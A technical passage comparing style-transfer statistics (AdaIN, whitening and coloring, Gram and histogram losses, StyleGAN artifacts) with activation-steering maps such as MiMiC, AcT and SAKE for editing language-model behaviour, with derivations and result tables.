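Whitening and coloring multiplies by $\Sigma_2^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2}$, which is not always equal to $A$, although both produce the covariance $\Sigma_2$. After whitening, the activations form a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. Rotating a round cloud leaves it round, so for any rotation $Q$ the matrix

$$\Sigma_2^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_1^{-1/2}$$

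gives the same final covariance. The individual points, though, end up in different places. A single channel has no rotations, but a flip does the same thing. Multiplying by $-\tfrac13$ instead of $\tfrac13$ in the first example still gives mean 2 and standard deviation 1, but sends 11 to 0 instead of 4, so the highest activations become the lowest.

Lu and colleagues inserted a random $Q$ into the whitening and coloring of a photograph, and the picture changed greatly even though the covariance still matched. They also tried different ways of whitening, which differ from each other by such a $Q$, and only the symmetric one, $\Sigma_1^{-1/2}$, gave reasonable pictures. They then looked for the matrix that changes the content activations least while still matching the style covariance, and found that it is $A$. In terms of Gatys's method, $A$ minimises the content loss subject to matching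 the style exactly.

According to Mroueh, plain whitening and coloring agrees with the transport map when the two covariance matrices commute ($\Sigma_1\Sigma_2=\Sigma_2\Sigma_1$). When they don't, the difference may still be small. For example, when the source variances are 4 and 1 with no correlation, and the target is the same as in the two-channel example, whitening and coloring sends (2, 0) to (0.89, 0.45), and the transport map sends it to (0.96, 0.59). The average squared distance moved is 1.63 with whitening and coloring and 1.56 with the transport map. With a half turn as $Q$, that average would be 12.4.

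### MiMiC: the smallest change that matches the statistics

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) derive the same map for language models without assuming that the activations are Gaussian. They consider functions of the form $Wx+b$ that move the activations of one set of texts, such as toxic comments, and leave the other set's activations unchanged. They prove two propositions about which function changes the activations least, by average squared distance.

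If the only requirement is that both sets end up with the same mean, the best function is the mean shift, $x+(m_2-m_1)$. A short argument shows why. Let $d$ be the displacement of a vector. Then

$$E\|d\|^2=\|E\,d\|^2+E\|d-E\,d\|^2$$

The requirement fixes the average displacement at $m_2-m_1$, so nothing can reduce the first term. The second term is zero only if every vector moves by the same amount. Singh and colleagues point out that earlier users of steering vectors had no such justification.

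They began with the mean because Belrose and colleagues had proved that no linear classifier can tell two sets apart better than chance if and only if their means are equal. Shifting one set's mean to match the other's therefore makes the sets indistinguishable to every linear classifier, though a nonlinear one may still tell them apart.

If the covariances must match too, and both have full rank, the best function is $T$ with the matrix $A$. Singh and colleagues call this method MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". They prove that after MiMiC, two vectors from the same set are on average exactly as far apart as two from different sets. A mean shift does not ensure this. In the one-channel example, the average squared distance is 18 between two shifted values, 2 between two target values, and 10 between one of each, so a classifier that used distances could still tell the sets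 apart.

Covariances are much harder to estimate than means. For 4,096 channels, the mean has 4,096 entries and the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones. The estimated matrix cannot have full rank unless there are more texts than channels. In one set of experiments, Singh and colleagues reduced Llama 2's vectors to 768 numbers each before fitting the map. They calculated the map with PythonOT, a software library that uses the domain-adaptation terms "source domain" and "target domain" for the two sets in its documentation. By default, the library's function adds a millionth to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrices, whereas CORAL adds 1.

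During generation, Singh and colleagues apply the map only to activations that are closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. In their toxicity test, matching the covariance worked better than the mean shift but made the text slightly less fluent.

### Activation Transport: one straight line per activation

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) avoids the large covariance matrix by treating each activation separately, as AdaIN does. Its method, Activation Transport (AcT), averages each activation over all the tokens in a text, which leaves one number per text. It then sorts the source numbers $a$ and the target numbers $b$ and pairs them in order, starting with the lowest of each.

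For a single channel, this pairing is already the optimal transport map, whatever the shapes of the distributions. *LASA* uses the same idea when it assigns target values by rank. But a language model can have millions of activations, and storing a full curve for each would take too much memory. AcT therefore fits a straight line, $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$, to the sorted pairs by minimising

$$\sum_i\left(b_{(i)}-\omega a_{(i)}-\beta\right)^2$$

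Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta=m_b-\omega m_a$, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the means. Write $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ for the sorted values minus their means. What remains to minimise is $\sum_i(\tilde b_i-\omega\tilde a_i)^2$, and setting its derivative with respect to $\omega$ to zero gives

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i\tilde a_i\tilde b_i}{\sum_i\tilde a_i^2}$$

The November 2024 preprint misprints the denominator as $\sum_i\tilde b_i^2$. With a source standard deviation of 3, a target standard deviation of 1 and distributions of the same shape, the correct slope is $\tfrac13$ and the printed one is 3. The printed formula would send 11 to 20 instead of 4. Rodríguez and colleagues have the correct denominator in the version published at ICLR 2025. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026), which builds on AcT, also divides by the source variance.

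AcT's slope equals AdaIN's slope, $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, multiplied by the correlation between the sorted source and target values, which is 1 only if the two samples have the same shape. For example, if the source values are 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the target values are 0, 0, 4 and 4, the least-squares slope is $16/20=0.8$, while AdaIN's is $2/2.24=0.89$. The mapped values are −0.4, 1.2, 2.8 and 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.79, compared with 2 for the target. Because the correlation can't exceed 1, AcT never makes the spread larger than the target's on the texts used for fitting, and usually makes it a little smaller.

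Three further choices affect how AcT works in practice:

- The strength $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the original and mapped values, as in AdaIN.
- When the aim is to remove a behaviour, AcT moves only values that lie between the lowest and highest source values seen during fitting. Outside that range, the line would be a guess.
- It fits the layers in order. After fitting one layer, it runs the texts through the model again with that layer's map in place and then fits the next, because an edit to one layer changes the activations in all later ones.

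AcT's maps for 52 normalisation layers in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, contain about 240,000 numbers and take up less than a megabyte. If the user fixes the strength and a map comes straight after a linear layer, a programmer can fold the map into that layer's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

Rodríguez and colleagues also put eight earlier steering methods in the form $\omega a+\beta$. Six of them have $\omega=1$, so they shift activations and never rescale them. The exceptions are Det-zero and AURA, which act on individual units that distinguish the two sets of texts. Det-zero fixes such a unit at a constant value, and AURA weakens it. This table gives most of the methods, with Mean-AcT as the authors' name for a mean shift used in the same way as AcT:

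| Method | Multiplier $\omega$ | Constant $\beta$ | Statistic taken over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | 1 | difference between two prompts | last token |
| Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | 1 | difference of means | last token |
| Inference-time intervention (inside attention heads) | 1 | difference of means, or a direction from a classifier | last token |
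| Det-zero | 0 | target mean | maximum |
| AURA | lower for units that separate the sets better | 0 | maximum |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | difference of means | average |
| Linear-AcT | least-squares slope | $m_b-\omega m_a$ | average |

A mean shift is enough if the two sets of activations have equal standard deviations. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted these for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma-2-2B and found that they differed.

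The same group used AcT to control style in two image generators, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX. They made the target set by adding style words, such as "cyberpunk", to 2,048 captions, and they averaged each activation over image positions instead of tokens. This is style transfer by a steering method, but the style comes from thousands of prompts rather than one painting.

### Where the likeness breaks down

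AdaIN calculates the source statistics afresh for each photograph. In the one-channel example, a photograph whose activations average 11 ends up with the painting's average of 2. A steering map uses fixed statistics computed from many texts, so a prompt whose activations average 11 ends up at 8 after a mean shift, or 4 after scaling as well. Prompts therefore keep much of what distinguishes them from one another, which is useful if a channel also carries the topic. However, the map matches the target statistics only over the collection as a whole, so a single prompt may not match them. In this respect steering is closer to CORAL and AdaBN, which also take their statistics from many inputs, than to style transfer.

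AdaIN also takes its measurements from the photograph it changes, so the photograph always belongs to the measured distribution. In steering, a user's prompt may resemble neither contrast set. Ordinary difference-of-means steering doesn't check for this, but *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), which uses the Gaussian map to update facts in a language model, does. Its source set contains prompts that depend on an outdated fact, such as who the US president is, and its target set contains the same prompts with added context that leads to the new answer. *SAKE* applies the map to a new prompt only if the prompt's representation is close enough to the centre of the source set.

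Steering also often involves a mismatch between the tokens measured and the tokens edited. Style transfer measures and edits every position, while steering methods usually measure the last token of each text, or an average over tokens, and then edit many individual tokens. An average varies less than the values that go into it. If a text had 100 independent tokens with a standard deviation of 3, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Real tokens are not independent, so the reduction is smaller, but a single token's activation may still lie far outside the range of averages used to fit the map. Singh and colleagues fitted MiMiC on last tokens and applied it at every generation step, and they suggest that this mismatch may be why it reduced toxicity less than the best methods.

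Rodríguez and colleagues compared fitting AcT on averages with fitting it on last tokens, using Gemma-2-2B. The unsteered model scored 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. AcT lowered this to 51.9% when fitted on averages and to 48.5% when fitted on last tokens, though fitting on last tokens gave slightly less toxic text. SAKE largely avoids the problem because it fits and applies its map at the final token of a prompt.

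The network after the edit also differs. AdaIN passes its edited activations to a decoder that was trained to produce images from such activations. A language model's later layers were trained only on ordinary activations, and steering does not retrain them. Whitening and coloring is closer to steering in this respect, because its decoders were trained only to reconstruct ordinary images. Lu and colleagues tried AdaIN with its own decoder and with decoders trained for reconstruction, and judged the results similar. This suggests that training the decoder on edited activations may matter less than one would expect, but they based that judgement on how example images looked, and the two versions also edited different numbers of layers.

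Even a reconstruction decoder has a simpler job than the later layers of a language model. It has to show what the activations contain, whereas the later layers keep computing with the edited vectors and combine them with those of other tokens. How much computation remains after the edit depends on the method. MiMiC and SAKE edit the last hidden state, just before the model turns it into word probabilities, while contrastive activation addition usually edits near the middle of the network. AcT edits many layers and adjusts each layer's map for the edits in earlier layers, but not for the computation that follows. Its successor, *LinEAS* (2025), trains the maps for all layers together.

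Finally, AdaIN edits a photograph's activations once and decodes them once, while a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A steered answer of 200 tokens involves about 200 edits at each chosen layer, and an odd early word can affect everything after it. Multi-step image generators, such as those Rodríguez and colleagues used, share some of this difficulty.

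Steering can also overshoot, because once the model has begun to write in the intended way, its activations may already be near the target. In the one-channel example, an activation of 2 is at the target mean, but a mean shift moves it to −1, three target standard deviations too low. The scale-and-shift map moves it to 1, one target standard deviation too low. MiMiC leaves such a value unchanged because it is already closer to the target mean than to the source mean.

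## Does it help to match more than the mean?

Whether matching more than the mean helps depends on the task. For editing facts in a language model, matching the covariance as well as the mean more than doubles how often the edit still works when the question is reworded. For removing toxicity, shifting the mean works about as well as a map that also rescales each channel. For images, the best-known problem comes from matching second moments while letting the mean change, as happens with the Gram matrix.

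### What the Gram matrix leaves open

For a single channel, the Gram matrix divided by the number of positions $M$ is the average squared activation. This equals the variance plus the square of the mean:

$$\frac{G}{M}=\sigma^2+\mu^2$$

*Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (Risser, Wilmot and Barnes, 2017) illustrates the problem with a plain grey image. Suppose a channel has the value $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ at every position. Its mean is 0.71, its standard deviation is 0, and $G/M$ is 1/2. If the channel is instead 0 at half of the positions and 1 at the other half, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and $G/M$ is $0.25+0.25$, again 1/2. The style loss between these two maps is zero, although one is flat grey and the other is black and white. In general, the loss doesn't change when the mean falls and the spread rises to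 compensate, or the reverse.

Correlations between channels do not seem to remove this freedom. Risser and colleagues considered changes of the form $Ax+b$ to the activations that keep the Gram matrix the same but produce new variances. With $m$ channels there are $m(m+1)$ unknowns and only $m(m+3)/2$ equations, so 64 channels give 4,160 unknowns and 2,144 equations. They also solved the equations numerically for randomly chosen means, covariances and new variances, and report finding a solution in every case.

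The effect is easiest to see when a program generates a large texture from a small sample. Brightness and contrast vary across the texture, and sharp changes of colour turn into gradients. Both problems get worse as the output gets larger. Most earlier papers showed outputs about as large as the sample, and at that size careful tuning can partly hide the problems.

The remedy is a histogram loss. For each channel, Risser and colleagues remap the output's activations so that their histogram matches the sample's. They then penalise the distance between the original activations $O$ and the remapped ones $R(O)$:

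$$L_{\text{histogram}}=\sum_l\gamma_l\left\|O_l-R(O_l)\right\|^2$$

Here $l$ runs over layers and $\gamma_l$ is a weight. The loss treats $R(O)$ as a fixed target at each step because comparing the two histograms directly would give a zero gradient, since a small change to an activation usually leaves it in the same bin. Risser and colleagues add this loss to the Gram loss at two layers of VGG-19. Their method needed about 700 iterations, whereas Gatys's was sometimes still unstable after 1,000.

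The grey example doesn't need a whole histogram. Matching the mean and the average square is enough, because if the mean is 0.71 and the average square is 1/2, the variance must be zero. AdaIN and the whitening-and-coloring transform avoid this ambiguity by matching the mean and the spread separately. Difference-of-means steering sets the mean but leaves the spread unchanged.

### Flicker in video

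In *Characterizing and Improving Stability in Neural Style Transfer*, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2017) also traced flicker in stylised video to the Gram matrix. Fast one-pass networks produce this flicker when they stylise a video frame by frame, even if consecutive input frames look identical.

The paper's explanation uses the trace of the style's Gram matrix, which is the sum of the squared activations. With one channel and one position, the style loss has two solutions, $S$ and $-S$, at a distance of $2S$. With one channel and two positions, the solutions form a circle of radius $S$. In general, every solution lies on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the trace. A larger trace allows solutions that are further apart, so a tiny change in the frame may make the network produce a very different picture. According to the paper's theorem, every point on the sphere is also a solution,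 but this is true only for one channel. With several channels, a solution must match every entry of the Gram matrix, not only its trace, so the solutions fill only part of the sphere.

To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained networks for twelve styles and ran them on videos of motionless scenes from a fixed camera, so consecutive frames differed only by sensor noise and imperceptible changes in light. The average squared difference between stylised frames rose with the trace at both layers they measured. Twelve styles is a small sample, and contrast could also explain the correlation. A style with strong contrasts probably has large activations, and it would also turn any small change in the input into a large difference between pixels.

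To fix this, they gave the network its own previous output as an extra input and penalised changes between frames that the motion in the video did not explain. They did not change the Gram matrix. For the style *Composition XIV*, the similarity between matching background patches in consecutive frames rose from 0.31 to 0.42, where 1 means identical.

### Means alone, or every moment

Li and colleagues matched only the means and got pictures comparable to those from matching Gram matrices, so they concluded that style transfer does not require second-order terms. The results still differed in detail. When they generated textures from the style loss alone, matching means (the linear kernel) gave thick strokes at the higher layers, while matching Gram matrices (the polynomial kernel) gave finer ones. The differences between methods also grew as the weight on style increased.

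Risser and colleagues compared statistics for generating textures and found that Gram matrices generally worked better than means. The two findings are compatible if the content loss supplies much of the fine structure that the means don't capture. Texture generation has no content image, so all the structure must come from the style statistics. But both groups judged example pictures by eye and reported no scores.

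In the same comparison, matching histograms alone kept brightness steadier than matching Gram matrices but could break up small structures, probably because a histogram describes one channel at a time and contains no information about which channels are active together. Matching both gave the best textures.

Other vision methods also go beyond the second moment, treating each channel separately. Central moment discrepancy, used in domain adaptation, compares each channel's mean, then the average squares, cubes and higher powers of the deviations from that mean, up to a chosen order. The squares measure spread and the cubes measure lopsidedness. Exact feature distribution matching, from style transfer, replaces each activation with the style activation of the same rank. Neither method would distinguish two distributions that differ only in the correlations between channels.

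### Covariance matching in language models

Singh and colleagues compared the mean shift with MiMiC, their map that also matches the covariance, on three tasks. The first used short biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 professions. They took the model's final activation vector for each biography and trained a simple classifier to predict the profession. The classifier identified members of a profession, such as surgeons, more reliably for one gender than the other. They measured bias as the difference between the two success rates, combined over all professions as a root mean square.

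A small network predicted gender from each vector with 96.8% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then used the steering maps to move the vectors it classified as male towards the female ones, and trained the profession classifier on the result.

| Model | Gender gap, unsteered | Mean shift | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
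| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

In Llama 2, the mean shift barely reduced the gap, but matching the covariance as well cut it by about 40%. In GPT-2, the mean shift alone achieved three quarters of the total reduction. The extra matching lowered accuracy only slightly. Llama 2's classifier was right 78.6% of the time without steering, 79.7% with the mean shift, and 78.3% when the covariance was matched too. Neither map guarantees a small gap, because the gap compares men and women within each profession, while the maps match the two genders as a whole.

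The second task was classifying tweets as positive or negative. Singh and colleagues varied how strongly sentiment correlated with dialect, African-American or Standard American English, and measured the classifier's bias as a gap between the two dialects. Matching the covariance as well as the mean brought no benefit on this task. When 80% of the African-American English tweets were positive, the gap was 0.134 without steering, 0.021 with the mean shift and 0.041 with MiMiC. The mean shift gave the smaller gap in seven of the ten versions of the data, and the two methods lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

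The third task was to make GPT-2 large write less toxic text. Singh and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and scored them with an automatic toxicity rater. They then took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these scores across prompts. They tried editing every activation as well as their usual selective editing.

| Map | Activations edited | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity of the output | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
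|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.39 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift | closer to toxic mean | 0.33 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Mean and covariance | closer to toxic mean | 0.29 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift | all | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Mean and covariance | all | 0.17 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

With selective editing, matching the covariance removed more toxicity than matching the mean alone, but damaged fluency more. Applying the mean shift to every activation gave a toxicity of 0.28, against 0.29 for the selective covariance map, with broadly similar damage to fluency. So at this level of toxicity, matching the covariance had no clear advantage over applying the mean shift more often. DExperts, which requires additional training, did better than any of the selective maps, with a toxicity of 0.21 and a perplexity of 27.15.

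The bottom row shows a risk of matching the covariance. MiMiC changes a vector $x$ by

$$T(x)-x=(m_2-m_1)+(A-I)(x-m_1)$$

A mean shift adds only the first part. The second part grows with the distance from the source mean $m_1$. Ordinary encyclopedia text probably lies far from the mean of a set of toxic comments, so the map can change it a lot.

### The largest gain: editing facts

Scialanga and colleagues ran a similar comparison for SAKE, which uses the same map to change a fact the model has learned. They replaced the map with a mean shift and kept everything else the same. On Counterfact, a standard set of such edits, they measured how often the model gave the new answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it.

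| Model | Original prompt, mean shift | Original prompt, SAKE | Paraphrases, mean shift | Paraphrases, SAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 85.1% | 97.0% | 35.5% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 91.1% | 97.7% | 40.7% | 82.0% |

The improvement on paraphrases is probably large because a mean shift preserves the differences between them. If one wording starts far from the average of the source prompts, it ends just as far from the average of the target prompts, where the model may give another answer. Matching the covariance can move such outliers closer to the target average.

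SAKE's advantage varied more on prompts that required the model to combine the new fact with another. For example, after the model is edited to name a different US president, a prompt might ask who the president's son is. On one group of these prompts, Llama 2's success rate was 20.8% with the mean shift and 44.3% with SAKE, while GPT-2-XL's rose only from 47.9% to 50.0%.

A weakness of this comparison is that it fixed the strength of the mean shift at 1. A higher strength might have worked better, as it did in a test by Rodríguez and colleagues, whose method, AcT, fits a separate line for each activation.

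### Scaling each channel

Rodríguez and colleagues tested a mean shift and AcT's scale-and-shift map under the same conditions, on two models. For toxicity, they used 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and counted toxic continuations. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted how often the model picked the one correct answer.

| Test | Unsteered | Mean shift | Scale and shift |
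|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-2-2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Truthfulness, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

The toxicity results differ by no more than the variation between runs. In Gemma, the mean shift did slightly less damage. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.98 to 14.21, while the scale-and-shift map raised it to 14.79. Adding scaling improved truthfulness by about one percentage point in Gemma and by less in Llama 3.

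The maps differed most clearly in the steering strength at which they worked best. For each of seven concepts, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted the maps on 700 sentences that contained the concept and 700 that did not. They then had Gemma-2-2B write 500 sentences at each strength and asked another language model whether the concept was present. The scale-and-shift map worked best at a strength of about 1, while the mean shift needed about 2.5. At its best strength, the scale-and-shift map typically produced the concept in 87% of sentences.

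At strength 1, both maps send the source mean to the same place, so the difference must come from the spread. Sentences about a single concept probably vary less than a random mixture, so scaling would pull each activation closer to the concept's mean. A mean shift keeps the original variation and may need to be larger to overcome it.

Scaling also makes it riskier to set the strength too high. At strength $\lambda$, the map multiplies differences between activations by $1-\lambda(1-\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the slope. In the earlier one-channel example, with a source mean of 5, a target mean of 2 and a slope of 1/3, the multiplier is zero at $\lambda=1.5$, so every activation becomes 0.5. At $\lambda=2$ the multiplier is −1/3, which reverses the order of the activations. This may be one reason Rodríguez and colleagues saw the text deteriorate quickly above a strength of 1.

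The scale-and-shift map worked best at a strength of 1 for toxicity, truthfulness and concepts, and for style in two image generators, which saves the user from searching for the best strength. Inference-time intervention, which adds a constant vector inside attention heads, needed strengths of 8 for toxicity in Gemma, 3 for toxicity in Llama 3, 2 for truthfulness and about 5 for concepts. At its best strength, though, it induced concepts about as well as the scale-and-shift map, with similar fluency.

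### Thousands of channels, hundreds of texts

These channel-by-channel maps leave out correlations between channels because correlations are hard to estimate. With 400 texts, the error in a channel's mean is typically 5% of its standard deviation, and the error in its variance is about 7% of the variance if the activations are Gaussian. Both errors are small enough for steering.

A full covariance matrix is harder to estimate. Suppose a model has 4,096 uncorrelated channels, each with variance 1, so that the true variance is 1 in every direction. A covariance matrix estimated from 400 texts would have zero variance in 3,697 directions and a variance of roughly 5 to 18 in the other 399. Even with 16,384 texts, four for every channel, the estimates would range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Real activations have some directions with much larger variance than the rest, and those are easier to estimate,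 but the estimates of the small variances remain unreliable. Whitening divides by the square roots of these small variances, which magnifies the errors.

There are three common ways round this:

- Ignore the correlations. AcT does so, and Dixon and colleagues describe its successor LinEAS as also using one line per activation. Rodríguez and colleagues had a further reason for keeping the maps simple, since AcT fits its layers in order and errors build up.
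- Keep only the directions with the most variance. Singh and colleagues did this for Llama 2 in the biography test.
- Add a constant $\varepsilon$ to each diagonal entry of both covariance matrices, a simple form of shrinkage. CORAL does this, and so does SAKE.

Shrinkage explains how SAKE can work with only about 100 paraphrases per edit. The map rescales activations only in directions in which the examples vary. In a direction where neither set of activations varies, both matrices have the value $\varepsilon$, so the map multiplies by $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\varepsilon}=1$ and only shifts the mean.

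The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters most where one set varies and the other doesn't. If the variance is 1 in the target set and 0 in the source set, the map multiplies by $\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 |

The large multipliers have no effect on the examples used for fitting, because those examples all have the same value in that direction. But a new prompt that differs from them by only 0.1 would move by about 100 with the smallest $\varepsilon$ in the table. Scialanga and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 for GPT-2-XL and 0.5 for Llama 2. SAKE also checks that a prompt is close to the source set, which gives some further protection.

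Some recent work on larger models avoids the problem by leaving covariances out. Abdullaev and colleagues, who tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, started from a theory that gives each cluster of activations its own covariance. In practice they used only the cluster means, because the covariance matrices were large and noisy and the full calculation could be slow and unstable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses second-order statistics to help choose the steering direction. It finds directions in which activations vary a lot for the target concept and little for competing concepts. It then uses these directions to filter a difference of means and adds the result as an ordinary steering vector. This doesn't change the spread of the activations, but it may steer them in a better direction.

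### When the extra moment is worth it

The case for matching the covariance is strongest for editing facts, because a prompt has one right answer and the activation has to end up where the model will produce it. For reducing toxicity, moving the activation in roughly the right direction can be enough, since many different continuations count as non-toxic. The results are mixed for removing bias from a classifier, where matching the covariance helped with gender but not with dialect. A developer can fit a mean-only map and a map that also matches the covariance to the same activations, then measure the bias that remains after each.

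Scaling each channel is a sensible default for inducing a concept. It needs only a few hundred texts and makes the steering strength easier to set, though a carefully tuned constant vector can match its results. The mean shift is the better starting point for toxicity.

These recommendations rest on fairly small models. Singh and Scialanga tested full covariance maps on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and Rodríguez and colleagues compared single-channel maps on models of up to 8 billion. Comparisons at a fixed strength can also mislead, because one map may have a stronger effect than another. *One Vector or Many?* addresses this by comparing difference-of-means steering with more complex maps both at equal strength and at strengths that leave the same amount of toxicity.

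## Why do a few extreme activations distort the result?

Take 99 values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add a single value of 100. The mean of all 100 values is 1, and the standard deviation is about 10:

$$\sqrt{\frac{99\times 1^2+100^2}{100}-1^2}\approx 10$$

AdaIN normalises these values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The extreme value becomes 9.9, and the spread of the other 99 falls from 1 to 0.1. If the extreme value had been 1,000, it would have become 9.95, and the spread of the others would have fallen to 0.01. The size of the extreme value therefore barely affects its own normalised value, but it sets the scale of all the others. The mean is less sensitive to the extreme value than the standard deviation is, but in the first case it still moves by one standard deviation of the ordinary values.

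### Droplets in StyleGAN's faces

StyleGAN is an image generator from NVIDIA that turns random numbers into realistic faces, using AdaIN to control the style at every resolution. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) investigated why most of its pictures contained a blob that looked like a water droplet, a flaw many users had noticed. Even when the blob wasn't visible in the finished picture, it was present in the activations, in every channel from a resolution of 64 by 64 upwards. This was puzzling because StyleGAN is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real photographs. That network should have detected the blobs, and training should then have removed them.

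AdaIN normalises each channel separately, which erases how strong the channels were relative to one another. The paper's hypothesis is that the blobs are useful because a spike at one spot can restore control over these relative strengths. Like the value of 100 above, the spike dominates its channel's standard deviation, so a taller spike makes the rest of the channel weaker after normalisation.

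When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization, the droplets disappeared completely. A second clue is that, with the normalization in place, the few pictures without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, were badly corrupted.

Simply leaving out the normalization has a cost. A style can amplify some channels tenfold or more, and unless something undoes this, users can't combine one face's style at some layers with another's at the rest. The replacement, weight demodulation, corrects the weights instead of the activations. A convolution computes each output channel $j$ as a weighted sum over the input channels $i$ and the positions $k$ in its filter. Multiplying input channel $i$ by a style factor $s_i$ has the same effect as multiplying its weights:

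$$w'_{ijk}=s_i\,w_{ijk}$$

If the inputs are independent and have standard deviation 1, the output has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}w'^2_{ijk}}$. Dividing the weights by this number brings the expected standard deviation back to 1:

$$w''_{ijk}=\frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}w'^2_{ijk}+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose an output has two weights, 3 and 4, and the style doubles the first input. The weights become 6 and 4, and dividing by $\sqrt{52}\approx7.2$ gives 0.83 and 0.55. The formula doesn't use the activations, so an extreme activation can't change the scale. But the standard deviation is right only if the assumption about the inputs holds.

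Demodulation removed the droplets and kept control over style. FID barely changed for faces (4.40 to 4.39) and improved for cars (3.27 to 3.04).

### Useful or accidental?

Removing the normalization showed that the droplets depend on it, but did not show that they serve a purpose. In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) argue that the droplets start by accident. StyleGAN adds random noise at every layer. When Tan and colleagues generated the same face again with new noise, the face hardly changed but the droplet moved.

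In their account, normalization then amplifies the accident. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of a channel's positions have much larger values than the rest. Normalising turns those large values into roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

After normalization, a facial feature that covers 10% of the positions has a value of 3, while a speck of 4 positions in a 32 by 32 grid has a value of 16. The speck is now stronger than the real feature, and later layers pass it on and amplify it again.

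Tan and colleagues also retrained the generator, removing or replacing one component at a time. Droplets still formed without the noise, so noise may determine where a droplet appears but isn't needed to produce one. The droplets disappeared only with pixel normalization, which divides the activation vector at each position by its own root mean square (the square root of the average squared activation). A spike then affects only its own position. But the pictures got worse, so Tan and colleagues propose a learned mixture of the two normalizations.

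Both accounts identify normalization as the cause. Pictures without droplets are corrupted, which supports the first account, because losing an accidental blemish should do no harm. The accounts could both be partly true if the generator learned to rely on spikes that began by chance.

### Why style transfer worked on VGG and not on ResNet

Extreme activations also cause problems where no layer normalises them, because a loss can be as sensitive to them as a normalisation layer is. Gatys and colleagues computed their Gram matrices from VGG-19. ResNet, a later network, recognises objects better, but style transfer based on it looks worse, copying colours without the brushstrokes.

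Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, traced the problem to ResNet's residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. They compared untrained networks with random weights, so that only the design differed. An untrained VGG can already transfer style fairly well. Removing all the residual connections from ResNet-50 improved the pictures drastically, and three further changes towards VGG's design, including smaller filters and simpler blocks, helped a little more. When they put the residual connections back into this near-copy of VGG, all the gains disappeared and the pictures were the worst of the series.

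The paper also reports activations for ten style images. In the networks with residual connections, the largest activations grew with depth until a few channels dominated the deep layers. The paper describes this as low entropy, since entropy is high when values are spread evenly and near zero when one value dominates. Activations stayed fairly even in the networks without residual connections.

The style loss exaggerates such peaks because it squares differences between products of activations. If one channel's activations are ten times larger than another's, its entry on the diagonal of the Gram matrix is 100 times larger, and the same relative error in that entry adds 10,000 times as much to the loss. The optimiser therefore reproduces mainly a few dominant patterns of the painting.

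The peaks probably build up because of the order of operations in a ResNet block:

$$F^{l}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(R(F^{l-1})+F^{l-1}\right)$$

Here $R$ is what the block computes, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The input $F^{l-1}$ has already passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative. A large value in it survives unless $R$ produces a large negative value in the same place, which may create large positive values elsewhere. The paper compares this to whack-a-mole. Moving the connection would reduce this problem, but one such change cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 62%.

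Wang and colleagues instead changed the loss and kept the network the same. Before computing the loss, they passed each layer's activations through a softmax, which replaces each activation $F$ with $e^{F}$ divided by the sum of all such terms in the layer. They then showed people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more like the style image.

| Comparison | Preferred the version with softmax |
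|---|---|
| Trained ResNet, with and without softmax | 83.0% |
| Untrained ResNet, with and without softmax | 84.3% |
| Trained VGG, with and without softmax | 51.7% |
| Trained ResNet with softmax, against ordinary trained VGG | 66.7% |

The softmax made no clear difference to VGG, as expected if VGG's activations are already even. Voters were asked only about style, so their votes don't show whether the photograph's content was preserved equally well.

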